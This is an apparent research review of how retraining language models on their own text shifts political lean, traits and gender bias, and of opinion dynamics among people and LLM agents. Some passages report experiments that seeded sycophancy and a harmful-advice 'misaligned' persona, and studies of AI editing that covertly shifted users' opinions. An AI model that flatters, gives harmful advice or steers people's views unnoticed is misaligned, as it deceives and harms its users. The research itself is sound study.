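Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American political news articles from 2012 to 2018. Equal numbers came from outlets that AllSides, a company that rates media bias, classes as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. The resulting model, generation 0, wrote 1,518 articles, which became the training text for generation 1, and the process continued to generation 10. A classifier trained on other articles from the same collection labelled the output. It had a macro F1 score of 0.92 on human-written articles.

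Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles were right-leaning, 47.9% were centrist and only about 5% were left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. With retraining, it rose to a peak of 67.6% at generation 6, then levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35%, so almost all the growth came from the left-leaning share, which must have been close to zero by generation 6. In one example, the model continued an NBC News piece about Donald Trump and immigration. From generation 0 on, it wrote "illegal immigrants" where the original had "undocumented", and by generation 4 its text praised Trump as "a man of action".

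The right-leaning share rose by 14 percentage points over six generations, which is too much for drift to explain. If each article were an independent random draw, the share would typically move by about 3 points. A pull towards GPT-2's original mix doesn't explain the rise either, because it would have stopped near 47%. The most likely contributor is greedy decoding, which Wang and colleagues used throughout and which can turn a slight preference into a consistent one.

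The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the model wrote each article in blocks of 64 tokens, each prompted with a passage from a human article, so balanced human text shaped the output of every generation. Second, the text was largely incoherent by generation 10. The classifier had learned from coherent articles labelled by outlet, so it is unclear what "right-leaning" means for incoherent text.

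The researchers also ran each version of the loop only once, and one comparison suggests that single runs may vary a lot. The model trained on human articles alone had a right-leaning share of 53.7%. At generation 10, the share was 41.9% when they kept 10% of the real articles in every round and 42.7% when they accumulated all earlier data, and both methods prevented most of the loss of quality. Adding some human text back should not have brought the share below 53.7%, so something else, such as chance or the amount of training, must have moved it by more than ten points.

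Wang and colleagues argue that political lean can shift without model collapse, and cite a retraining chain that started with articles from only centrist outlets. With 10% real articles in each round, the text stayed coherent while the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They call this bias amplification, but the human corpus was entirely centrist, so a model that copied it perfectly would have scored close to 100%. The rise may only mean the model was still learning its corpus.

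Their other evidence comes from inside the network. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed in step with political lean, 1,033 had weights that changed in step with text quality, and 389 were in both groups. If the groups were unrelated, about 364 neurons would be in both by chance. This fits the view that the two changes are largely separate, although correlations can't establish that these neurons caused either change.

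### Senators' tweets that moved towards neutral

Kovač and colleagues used tweets that US senators posted in 2021. A large Llama model scored each tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), and the researchers split the tweets into a left-wing and a right-wing part. They built five corpora, in which 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the tweets came from the left-wing part, and ran the twenty-generation loop five times on each. They picked the base model for each generation at random from four with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

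The change in average lean depended on the corpus. Chains trained on strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing corpora moved towards neutral. A moderately left-wing corpus led to output further to the left, and a moderately right-wing one led to output on the left. Kovač and colleagues call these results reduction, amplification and reversal of bias, respectively. All three would follow from a single pull towards a point somewhat left of neutral, since chains that began to the right of that point moved left and those that began far to its left moved right.

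The base models' prior tendencies could supply such a pull. With the same base model in every generation, the results were broadly similar, though Falcon3's output was somewhat more left-wing and Llama's somewhat less. Random drift would have moved different runs in different directions. It would also have had to outweigh the fresh human tweets with the original lean that were added to the pool in each generation.

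*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) points out that, with enough data, a retrained model matches the corpus within each context, even if some contexts become more common than others. A model's overall lean can therefore change because it writes more about certain subjects, even if what it writes about each one stays the same. Kovač and colleagues' scores don't separate a change of subject from a change of stance.

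Sampling may also have played a part. The team used a temperature of 1.5, which would turn a 60/40 split between two tokens into about 57/43, and min-p sampling, which removes every token less than a fifth as likely as the most likely one. Min-p could remove extreme views that depend on rare wording, despite the high temperature.

In tests on a general collection of tweets, the losses in quality and diversity depended on the share of new text written by models. When that share was one sixteenth, almost nothing changed over twenty generations. The losses grew at one eighth and one quarter, and levelled off at about a half. Using up to twenty models per generation instead of one didn't alter this pattern. The paper doesn't report the share for the political runs, so it isn't clear how much model-written text the shifts in lean required.

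With Wikipedia text, by contrast, losses were largest at intermediate synthetic shares. Kovač and colleagues suggest that models learn more readily from text that fits their existing tendencies, and so learn less from human text when synthetic text is also available. That would be the closest thing to a confidence bound in these experiments. However, they tested the idea only in a toy simulation, where a learner gave extra weight to even numbers. The extra weight didn't depend on how far a number was from the learner's current output, so the simulation is closer to a fixed prior than to bounded confidence.

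Another experiment mixed text from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter. The researchers tested whether properties of the human text from each site, such as its diversity, predicted losses of quality or diversity in what the model wrote for that site and for the others. They found 18 significant links out of 36 possible within a site, but only 3 out of 72 possible between sites. About 3 or 4 of those 72 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the data give no sign of influence between sites. A change in the politics of generated tweets might leave generated encyclopedia articles largely unchanged, but nobody has run this test on the views expressed in the text.

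### Why more neutral text doesn't establish averaging

In the political runs, neutral tweets replaced extreme ones while the share of moderate ones held steady. A change in how common each kind of tweet is would produce this result, even though it resembles people compromising.

Suppose that 10% of tweets are far left, 20% moderately left, 40% neutral, 20% moderately right and 10% far right. In each generation, some tendency of the model multiplies the extreme shares by 0.8 and the neutral share by 1.1, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. The shares are 8%, 20%, 44%, 20% and 8% after one generation, and 3%, 18%, 58%, 18% and 3% after five. The moderate shares have hardly changed, and no individual tweet has changed its political lean.

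Bounded confidence would normally change the moderate shares. In the earlier five-position example, where agents two positions apart move to the position between them, the moderate shares grow first and the neutral share initially stays the same. If the bound covered the whole scale, everyone, including the moderates, would end up in the centre. The moderate share can stay steady for a while if as many agents arrive from the extremes as leave for the centre, so the data don't rule out averaging, but they give no reason to prefer it.

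The non-neutral tweets provide better evidence. When the researchers left out the neutral tweets, the pull to the left became stronger, whereas averaging would have drawn the remaining tweets towards the middle of the distribution. The researchers suggest that two tendencies were at work, one towards neutral text and one towards the left.

A score of 50 can also mean that a tweet is vague. "Congress must act now" takes no side, and a judge model would probably rate it neutral. If retraining removes names, numbers and specific demands, more tweets will be vague in this way, even if the model has not become more moderate on any issue. The share of tweets that scored exactly 50 rose steadily, which fits this explanation, although a judge model that tends to give round scores would also produce a peak there. Non-political tweets became only slightly more common.

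### Traits that mostly held or faded

Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits and tested whether training the models on their own output would strengthen it. The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and a "misaligned" persona that gives harmful advice. The researchers instilled each trait with a small set of example texts. In each later cycle, they usually restarted from the original model and trained it on the previous model's output. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

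Traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. These runs covered only three traits, since the others made little sense in documents. The rule for counting amplification is rather generous, because a temporary rise in any later cycle is enough.

Traits were more likely to grow when the corpus was tiny. On one model, misalignment and bliss grew when each cycle used 30 documents but held steady or faded with 50. In chat training, 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle kept bliss nearly constant. This pattern is consistent with drift, which is stronger in small samples. The results also depended heavily on the random seed. When the team repeated chat runs that had shown amplification, it recurred in 43 of 170 repeats that reused the first model with the trait, but in only 1 of 170 when that model was retrained too. Fading is instead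 consistent with a pull towards the original model, from which each cycle restarted.

The result was different for preference training, which in each cycle made the latest model's answers more probable and the original model's answers less probable. No person judged the answers; the experiment was designed as if users always prefer the newest model. When each cycle continued from the previous weights, bliss increased strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment barely, while superstitious optimism increased in most settings. When each cycle restarted from the original weights, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception was the setting with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where growth ended after the second cycle.

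Restarting probably made such a difference because a short training run can move a model only so far. If every run added 10 points to a trait, five runs that each continued from the last would add 50, whereas five runs that each restarted from the original model would all end 10 points above it. Continuing from the previous weights wasn't enough by itself, since a test with document training and no restarts found no amplification. The growth also seems to need a repeated push in one direction.

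In these runs, a trait sometimes became more extreme without the model's output narrowing. Roe and colleagues estimated how many plausible next tokens a model had at each point, and this number initially rose along with the trait. It fell sharply only in runs where the text became incoherent. However, sentences became much shorter even in runs that the judge still rated as fairly coherent.

The traits in these experiments are closer to personality than to politics, and 12 questions measure a trait only roughly. Still, the results suggest that repeatedly updating one model on user preferences is riskier than training a fresh model on its predecessor's text.

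### Gender gaps that widened before ability fell

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied stereotypes about occupations. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on 27,752 human biographies divided equally among 28 professions, and then on biographies it had written. Depending on the run, the model either continued from the first 30 tokens of a human biography or wrote a new one given three examples.

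In the bias test, the model was given a person's biography and chose between their real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. The gender gap is the difference between its accuracy on men's and women's biographies, combined across professions as a root mean square. General ability is the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%.

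| Training text | Gap at start | After 1 round | Last round | MMLU at start | After 1 round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 34.6 |
| Continuations, weights carried over | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 32.1 |
| New biographies, weights carried over | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.5 | 42.1 | 40.6 | 24.6 |
| Continuations, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.9 | 42.1 | 42.2 | 39.1 |
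| New biographies, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 42.1 | 41.5 | 37.3 |

With continuations, the gap widened in the first round while MMLU scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed it. Perplexity on the training text also improved as the gap grew.

MMLU also fell in the human-only runs, almost as far as with continuations and carried-over weights, so much of the loss of ability probably came from training repeatedly on only biographies. The gap stayed between 11 and 13 in the human-only runs, which makes model-written text the likely cause of its growth in other runs. In the third row, the gap first rose to 18.8 and then returned almost to its starting value, while MMLU dropped to the level of guessing. The model also chose the right profession in 72% of cases instead of 80%, so the smaller gap came with a general loss of ability.

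With continuations and carried-over weights, three professions (attorneys, nurses and pastors) contributed 57% of the squared gap in the last round. The model was 9 points more accurate for female nurses than for male nurses at the start, and 43 points more accurate at the end. But the gap for fashion models changed direction twice, which suggests a good deal of noise. Proskurina and colleagues give one figure per round and don't report the variation between runs.

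### What each process would predict

The table compares the main findings with the processes described in earlier sections.

| Finding | Averaging | Drift | Sharpened sampling | Prior tendency | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning news grows, centre steady | No, the centre should grow | Too weak | Yes, if the likeliest wording leans right | Only up to about 47% | Not used |
| Neutral tweets replace extreme ones | Partly, but moderates should change | No, runs should differ | Possible | Yes | Not used |
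| Moderately right-wing tweets end up on the left | No | No | Possible | Yes | Not used |
| Traits hold or fade after restarts | Holding only | Both, and occasional growth | Common traits grow, rare ones fade | Fading | Not used |
| Traits grow under continued preference training | No | No | No, restarted runs used it too | No | Yes |
| Gender gaps widen | No, they should shrink | Not consistently | Yes | No, the starting gap was smaller | Not used |

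Averaging doesn't explain any of these findings better than the alternatives. Prior tendencies and sampling settings could together explain most of the changes in the news and the tweets, but no experiment varied both while holding everything else fixed. Selection explains the clearest case of growth, but that experiment had selection built in and doesn't show what real users would choose.

Le ran a retraining chain that isolates the effect of selection more cleanly, though on wording rather than attitudes. When Le kept only the samples that a small pretrained model found most likely, the variety of three-word sequences collapsed. Keeping a random half had no such effect, so the loss came from which samples were kept rather than from having fewer of them.

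### Did any distribution split?

Kovač and colleagues came closest to reporting a full distribution of views, using eight bins of political lean. Wang and colleagues counted left, centre and right articles, which is enough to show an empty centre but not a gap between, for example, moderate and extreme conservatives. Roe and colleagues mainly reported average scores, which can't show a split. Proskurina and colleagues compared groups of people and didn't use a scale of views.

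None of the experiments found a model whose views had split into separate camps. In the news articles, about a third of the output remained centrist and one side nearly vanished. In the tweets, the share of neutral output grew. The corpus with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing tweets came closest to starting with two camps, but senators also write many neutral tweets, so a middle already existed before retraining.

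Something like a split appeared between runs. When Roe and colleagues seeded hopelessness with slightly different numbers of examples, some chains reached scores of 83 to 99, while others with similar numbers of examples fell back to between 2 and 5. The pooled answers from all the chains would form two groups with little in between. The groups can't have formed by influencing each other, because each chain trained only on its own output. The high-scoring models mostly repeated phrases such as "I'm sorry".

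### What released models can and cannot show

Commercial models often lean left. On a scale from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal), seven of the eight models in *PoliticsBench* scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, which was not reliably different from zero. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) placed every model it tested in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire.

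Models agree less on other subjects. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, many of them international disputes such as Kashmir, and found that all nine leaned the same way on only eight issues. Changing the language of the prompt affected the stance more than any other prompting method in the study. Researchers who compare releases therefore have to keep the prompt's language and wording fixed.

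Models could have similar views because they learned from each other's text or, equally, because they share common sources. *The Hidden Bias* attributes the shared lean to similar training data, mostly from Western societies. Developers also use similar post-training methods. Comparing models at a single date can't separate these explanations.

Comparing successive releases shows the direction of change but still doesn't identify its cause. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hamilton in which GPT-3.5-turbo wrote stories with less diverse perspectives than earlier OpenAI models had. According to OpenAI, that model's training data ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so chatbot text on the web can't have caused the difference. Post-training is a more plausible explanation.

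*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) fine-tunes models towards one side of a cultural value. It measures a model's default lean separately from its ability to take the opposite side when asked, and describes losses in both. A model whose default answers have narrowed may still be able to write from other perspectives, so testing only its default answers gives an incomplete picture.

Models can also change, or appear to change, between releases. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) does not establish whether changes in political behaviour come from model updates, new safety restrictions or outside events.

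The effect of retraining could easily be hard to distinguish from the effects of these other causes. Suppose models favour a policy 20 percentage points more often than human writers do and supply a tenth of the next pretraining corpus. Copying would then shift the next model 2 points toward the policy. A developer who rewrote the guidelines for preference training could shift it much further, in either direction.

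Researchers can therefore check whether users now meet a narrower range of views by sampling each successive release many times with the same prompts. To measure how much of a change comes from retraining, a developer would have to train two models by the same method, one with model-written text in its corpus and one without, and compare them before post-training.

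## Do the people and AI agents in the loop follow bounded confidence?

Training changes how common each view is without moving one view towards another, but people can change their minds after reading what a model wrote. Some of them then publish text, which developers may collect to train the next model. AI agents, which are language models set up to act or converse over many steps, also respond to each other and leave text behind. Bounded confidence could enter the loop through these people and agents if they respond to views close to their own and ignore distant ones.

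### Does influence stop at a certain distance?

In the long run, a sharp limit on influence has very different effects from a gradual decline with distance. Suppose half a population is at 0.2 and half at 0.8, and everyone meets one random person per round. If people always ignore the other camp, the gap lasts forever. If they respond to one in twenty encounters with the other camp, moving halfway each time, the gap halves in about 27 rounds.

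Experiments mostly suggest that influence declines gradually as opinions grow far apart. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013), Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions, such as the length of the Mississippi, and let them revise their answers after seeing someone else's. Influence was strongest when the two answers were a moderate distance apart and weakened gradually at very large distances. Adams, White and Araujo point out in *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) that one could derive a confidence bound from these results, but it would miss much of the pattern, because people's responses also depended on how confident they and the other person were.

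Other evidence is mixed. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes a survey experiment on wealth redistribution in which people who felt close to a peer were more likely to converge with them, as bounded confidence predicts. In *An Empirical and Simulation Investigation of Bounded Confidence and Negative Influence*, Tang, Snijders and Flache (2025) call the evidence for both bounded confidence and repulsion debatable.

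Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, tested directly for repulsion and found that neither large disagreement nor dislike pushed opinions apart. In the first study, students rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 100, saw a rating that supposedly came from another participant but that the researchers had prepared, and revised their own. The second study paired real students and also gave them reasons to dislike their partner, including a stigmatising message.

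The broadest comparison comes from Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*. They used the rule

change in opinion = c × k(distance) × (other opinion − own opinion),

where c sets the overall strength of influence. In the older averaging models, k is constant. Under bounded confidence, it drops to zero at the bound, and in a softer version it declines smoothly. The researchers fitted these and other curves to 15 datasets, from laboratory games to Reddit threads and votes in the US Congress. They then tested how well each curve predicted opinion changes in people left out of the fitting.

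Influence was attractive at every observed distance. When one of the standard formulas fitted best, its curve was almost always close to constant, so the data gave little reason to prefer either a sharp bound or a smooth decline. A more flexible curve fitted better than the constant one in 9 of 14 datasets, and it resembled bounded confidence in the House and Senate data.

The congressional result is weak evidence of persuasion. The researchers estimated legislators' positions from their votes and treated frequent cosponsors of bills as possible influences. These positions cluster by party, so party pressure could produce the same curve without any persuasion.

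The comparison may also underestimate bounded confidence, because the researchers removed cases in which an opinion didn't change. These made up 56% to 61% of the responses in the data from Takács and colleagues. A confidence bound predicts no change when two opinions are far apart, so removing these cases discards some of the relevant evidence.

An online game by Adams and colleagues avoids this problem because no answer matched the starting position exactly. Players had to locate a hidden dot. They saw a circle that was always a reliable guide to its position, then a second circle labelled as 20%, 50% or 80% reliable, and then drew their own. Thompson and colleagues treat the centre of the first circle as a player's initial opinion. They estimate that players responded to the second circle 81% of the time when it was labelled 80% reliable, and 45% of the time when it was labelled 20% reliable.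 With the 80% label, players were more likely to stay near the first circle if the second was far from it, but those who did respond moved a roughly constant fraction of the distance. Distance may therefore affect whether people respond more than it affects the fraction they move, though locating a dot is very different from forming a political opinion.

People also limit their exposure by choosing whom to follow. In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) found that Reddit and Twitter users' contacts held opinions closer to their own than chance would produce, especially when users followed the contact rather than only replying. The study summarises the opinions of each user's contacts by the interval that contains them all. Such an interval always exists, so it can't distinguish a sharp bound from a gradual decline. The study also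 doesn't show that contacts changed each other's opinions, since people may follow those who already agree with them.

### When a model edits what people write

Some platforms have offered AI tools that improve users' posts or explain other people's. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which conversations with models persuaded people, and others in which writing assistance shifted the opinions people expressed without their noticing. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) cites evidence that a group of AI agents shifts people's stated opinions more than a single agent does. To test for a confidence bound, researchers would need to measure how these effects vary with the distance between the opinion in the AI text and the person's own.

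Tsirtsis and colleagues measured how models change the text itself by asking nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's meaning. Classifiers then scored the original and edited texts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). All the models introduced some bias. When improving posts, for example, Gemma 3 shifted them in favour of feminism and against atheism. A model's bias on a topic correlated only moderately with the opinion it gave when asked directly (r = 0.41), so its stated opinion isn't enough to predict how it edits.

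The researchers then put such edits into a model of a social network. Each person has an original opinion, to which they always give some weight s. The rest of their next opinion is an average of their contacts' posts, after AI editing. In the simplest version, an edit turns an opinion x into

mx + (1 − m)ν,

so it moves every post part of the way towards a fixed point ν. If everyone has the same s and total influence is balanced across the network, the population's average eventually shifts by

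(1 − s)/(s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

times the average bias that one round of editing would introduce.

For example, suppose opinions average 0.45 at first and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards 0.75. Editing everyone's posts once would shift the average by 0.03. The table shows what happens when people keep reading and responding to edited posts.

| Weight on original opinion (s) | Multiple of one-off bias | Final average opinion |
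|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 0.65 |

The bias grows because people absorb part of it, write from their new opinions, and have their posts edited again. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using Gemma 3 to edit posts about abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The editing bias was measured, but the amplification was only simulated, and it depends on readers responding to edited posts as the model assumes.

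This model has no confidence bound, since people give their contacts fixed weights however far apart their opinions are. A bound could change the effect considerably. For example, AI editing might move a post from 0.4 to 0.5 in a population with a bound of 0.3. A reader at 0.75 would have ignored the original but now moves down towards the edited version. A reader at 0.15 would have moved up towards the original but now ignores the post. An edit in favour of a policy could thus make a supporter less supportive and cause an opponent to ignore the post.

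Platforms can also change such a bias through the instructions they give a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced a feature on X in which the Grok model explains posts, and ran it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Its explanations backed the anti-abortion posts more often. The researchers traced most of the difference to an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", and without that instruction the bias was no longer statistically significant. If AI-edited posts and explanations enter a training corpus, this kind of bias enters with them, even if no reader has changed their mind.

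People can also narrow the range of available text by choosing cheaper sources. In Andrew Peterson's model of knowledge collapse, people can learn from the full range of knowledge or, at a lower cost, from AI that leaves out the rarest parts. If those parts make up 10% of the full range and three quarters of people use only the AI, the rarest parts fall to 2.5% of what people learn. People in this model choose based on cost and expected benefit, regardless of how far a view lies from their own.

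### Where groups of AI agents settle

AI agents that read each other's messages are more like the agents in opinion models than training texts are, because an agent can express different views in different rounds. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, gave 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash starting positions on topics such as Bitcoin and veganism. In each of 80 rounds, every agent read its neighbours' statements and wrote a new statement of its own. The prompts told each agent how much weight to give its own previous opinion.

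The agents usually came close to agreement, and disagreement fell at about the speed that simple averaging predicts for each network. But averaging correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, about the same as guessing. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could still turn against it, while groups discussing veganism tended to end up in favour of it.

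A small pull towards the model's own leaning could explain this. If agents averaged their neighbours' opinions in each round and then moved 5% of the way towards that leaning, their starting average would contribute less than 2% of the outcome after 80 rounds. The leaning would have the same effect as the fixed point ν in the editing model.

The wording of a statement can matter as much as its subject. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents discuss whether a ship remains the same after all its parts have been replaced. The agents came to agree with the statement under discussion, whether it was that the ship is the same or that it is different. They may therefore have agreed more because the models readily accept statements than because the agents influenced one another.

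Agents can also change their views without hearing from anyone else. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) compared groups of 25 agents with the same agents alone, each seeing only its own earlier replies. The agents had different occupations and starting views, ran on one of three small open models, and discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections. A separate model scored their views from −1 to 1. The table shows averages across runs.

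| | Variance, round 1 | Variance, round 10 | Distance from neutral, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.573 | 0.324 | 0.60 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.573 | 0.075 | 0.81 |
| Mostly near neighbours | 0.573 | 0.165 | 0.74 |
| Two loosely linked blocks | 0.573 | 0.097 | 0.77 |

The agents working alone lost much of their variance in the second round and little after that. Groups lost more variance in 98 of 108 comparisons. The groups' views started at an average distance of 0.70 from neutral and moved further away, whereas averaging would have brought these evenly balanced groups close to neutral. In 53 runs, all the agents that took a side ended up on the same side.

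Only 2 of the 108 runs ended in a split, with at least seven agents holding firm views on each side. About half the agents had instructions to give more weight to information that supported their beliefs, but this seldom kept the group divided. Neither simple averaging nor bounded confidence therefore describes these groups well, and a shared leaning strengthened by discussion describes them better.

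### When agents stay in separate groups

An explicit rule about who may communicate can produce lasting groups. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had ten agents repeatedly choose among ten invented words and try to agree on one. One pairing rule allowed two agents to interact only if their preferences among the words had been similar enough in the previous round. This works much like a confidence bound, although the words have no order or midpoint.

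In groups made up of four different models, the similarity rule led to agreement in the final round of 21 out of 189 runs, but none of these groups stayed in agreement throughout the last 20 rounds. The rule made agreement harder both by keeping dissimilar agents apart and by leaving some agents without partners. When the researchers kept the same participants in each round but paired them at random, the number of agreements rose to 31. It rose to 78 when they spread the same number of meetings more evenly among the agents.

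None of 27 groups ever agreed when the pairing still favoured similar agents, even though every agent had a partner in every round. Groups whose agents couldn't remember past meetings never ended in agreement, even with random partners.

Separation affects some models less than others. Cau, Failla and Rossetti placed 100 agents in networks, half strongly agreeing and half strongly disagreeing with a statement about the same ship. Llama agents quickly moved towards agreement when most links joined agents with opposite views, but several positions remained when links joined only agents with the same view. Gemma agents barely moved in any network unless the researchers told them what their neighbours thought. With that information, they often moved towards agreement in mixed networks but stayed split when links joined only agents with the same view. Without it, their split looked like two lasting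 camps under bounded confidence, but they also resisted change when most of their contacts disagreed with them.

In an earlier study, *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics*, Betz (2021) built agents from GPT-2 that exchanged posts about legalising drugs, and used an explicit confidence bound in one condition. When agents only passed on existing posts, they polarised if they favoured posts that confirmed their opinion or peers who shared it, as agents in formal models do. When they also wrote new posts, their tendencies as authors dominated the conversation. This second result matters for the retraining loop, because models there continually add new text.

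In all these studies, the agents' prompts and remembered messages changed while the model's weights stayed fixed. A fresh copy of the model would start a new conversation unaffected by the first. The conversation can affect later models only if someone saves the text and trains them on it.

Training on such conversations could nevertheless exaggerate a model's leaning. Suppose a model favours a policy in 60% of its separate answers, and groups of 25 agents built on it always adopt their initial majority view. About 85% of the groups would start with a majority in favour. A new model that copied their final answers would favour the policy 85% of the time, even though each agent had only a 60% chance of starting in favour. Keeping the majority answer from several samples has the same effect.

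### Combining opinion change with retraining

A combined model would need separate rules for people and for training. If Pₜ is the distribution of people's opinions and pₜ the distribution of views in the model's text, one generation could take the form

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ changed by reading human and model text

hₜ₊₁(x) = v(x)Pₜ₊₁(x) / (average of v under Pₜ₊₁)

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)hₜ₊₁ + λ × (pₜ after selection).

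Bounded confidence belongs in the first line, where a smooth decline in influence could replace the sharp bound. Published text influences readers but doesn't change in response, so it acts like a stubborn agent until the next model replaces it. The second line turns opinions into human text, h, using the weight v(x) because people with some opinions write more than others. The third line mixes this text with selected model text, where λ is the synthetic share, and assumes that the new model copies the mixture. Drift, sampling settings and the model's prior would modify that line, and users' changing preferences could also affect selection.

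A small example shows why the rules need to run together. Half of people hold an opinion of 0.3 and half hold 0.7. The confidence bound is 0.25, so neither group influences the other. Text from a model that writes only at 0.5 is within the bound for both groups. In each generation, people move a tenth of the way towards the average of the model text within their bound. The table compares a model that never changes with one retrained on equal amounts of its own text and new human text.

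| Generation | Lower camp, unchanged model | Lower camp, retrained model | Retrained model's text at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.382 | 0.343 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.430 | 0.345 | 0.1% |

The upper camp mirrors the lower one. The unchanged model eventually brings everyone to 0.5. The retrained model copies more and more text from the two camps, so it loses the middle position before the camps can meet. They stop at about 0.345 and 0.655, too far apart to influence each other. If the confidence bound were below 0.2, people would ignore the model's original text and neither camp would move.

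To fit a combined model to real data, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and record what they read, how their opinions change and what they publish. They would also need to know how much of this published writing enters the next training corpus. With only the texts, they would struggle to tell people who changed their minds from people who started or stopped writing.
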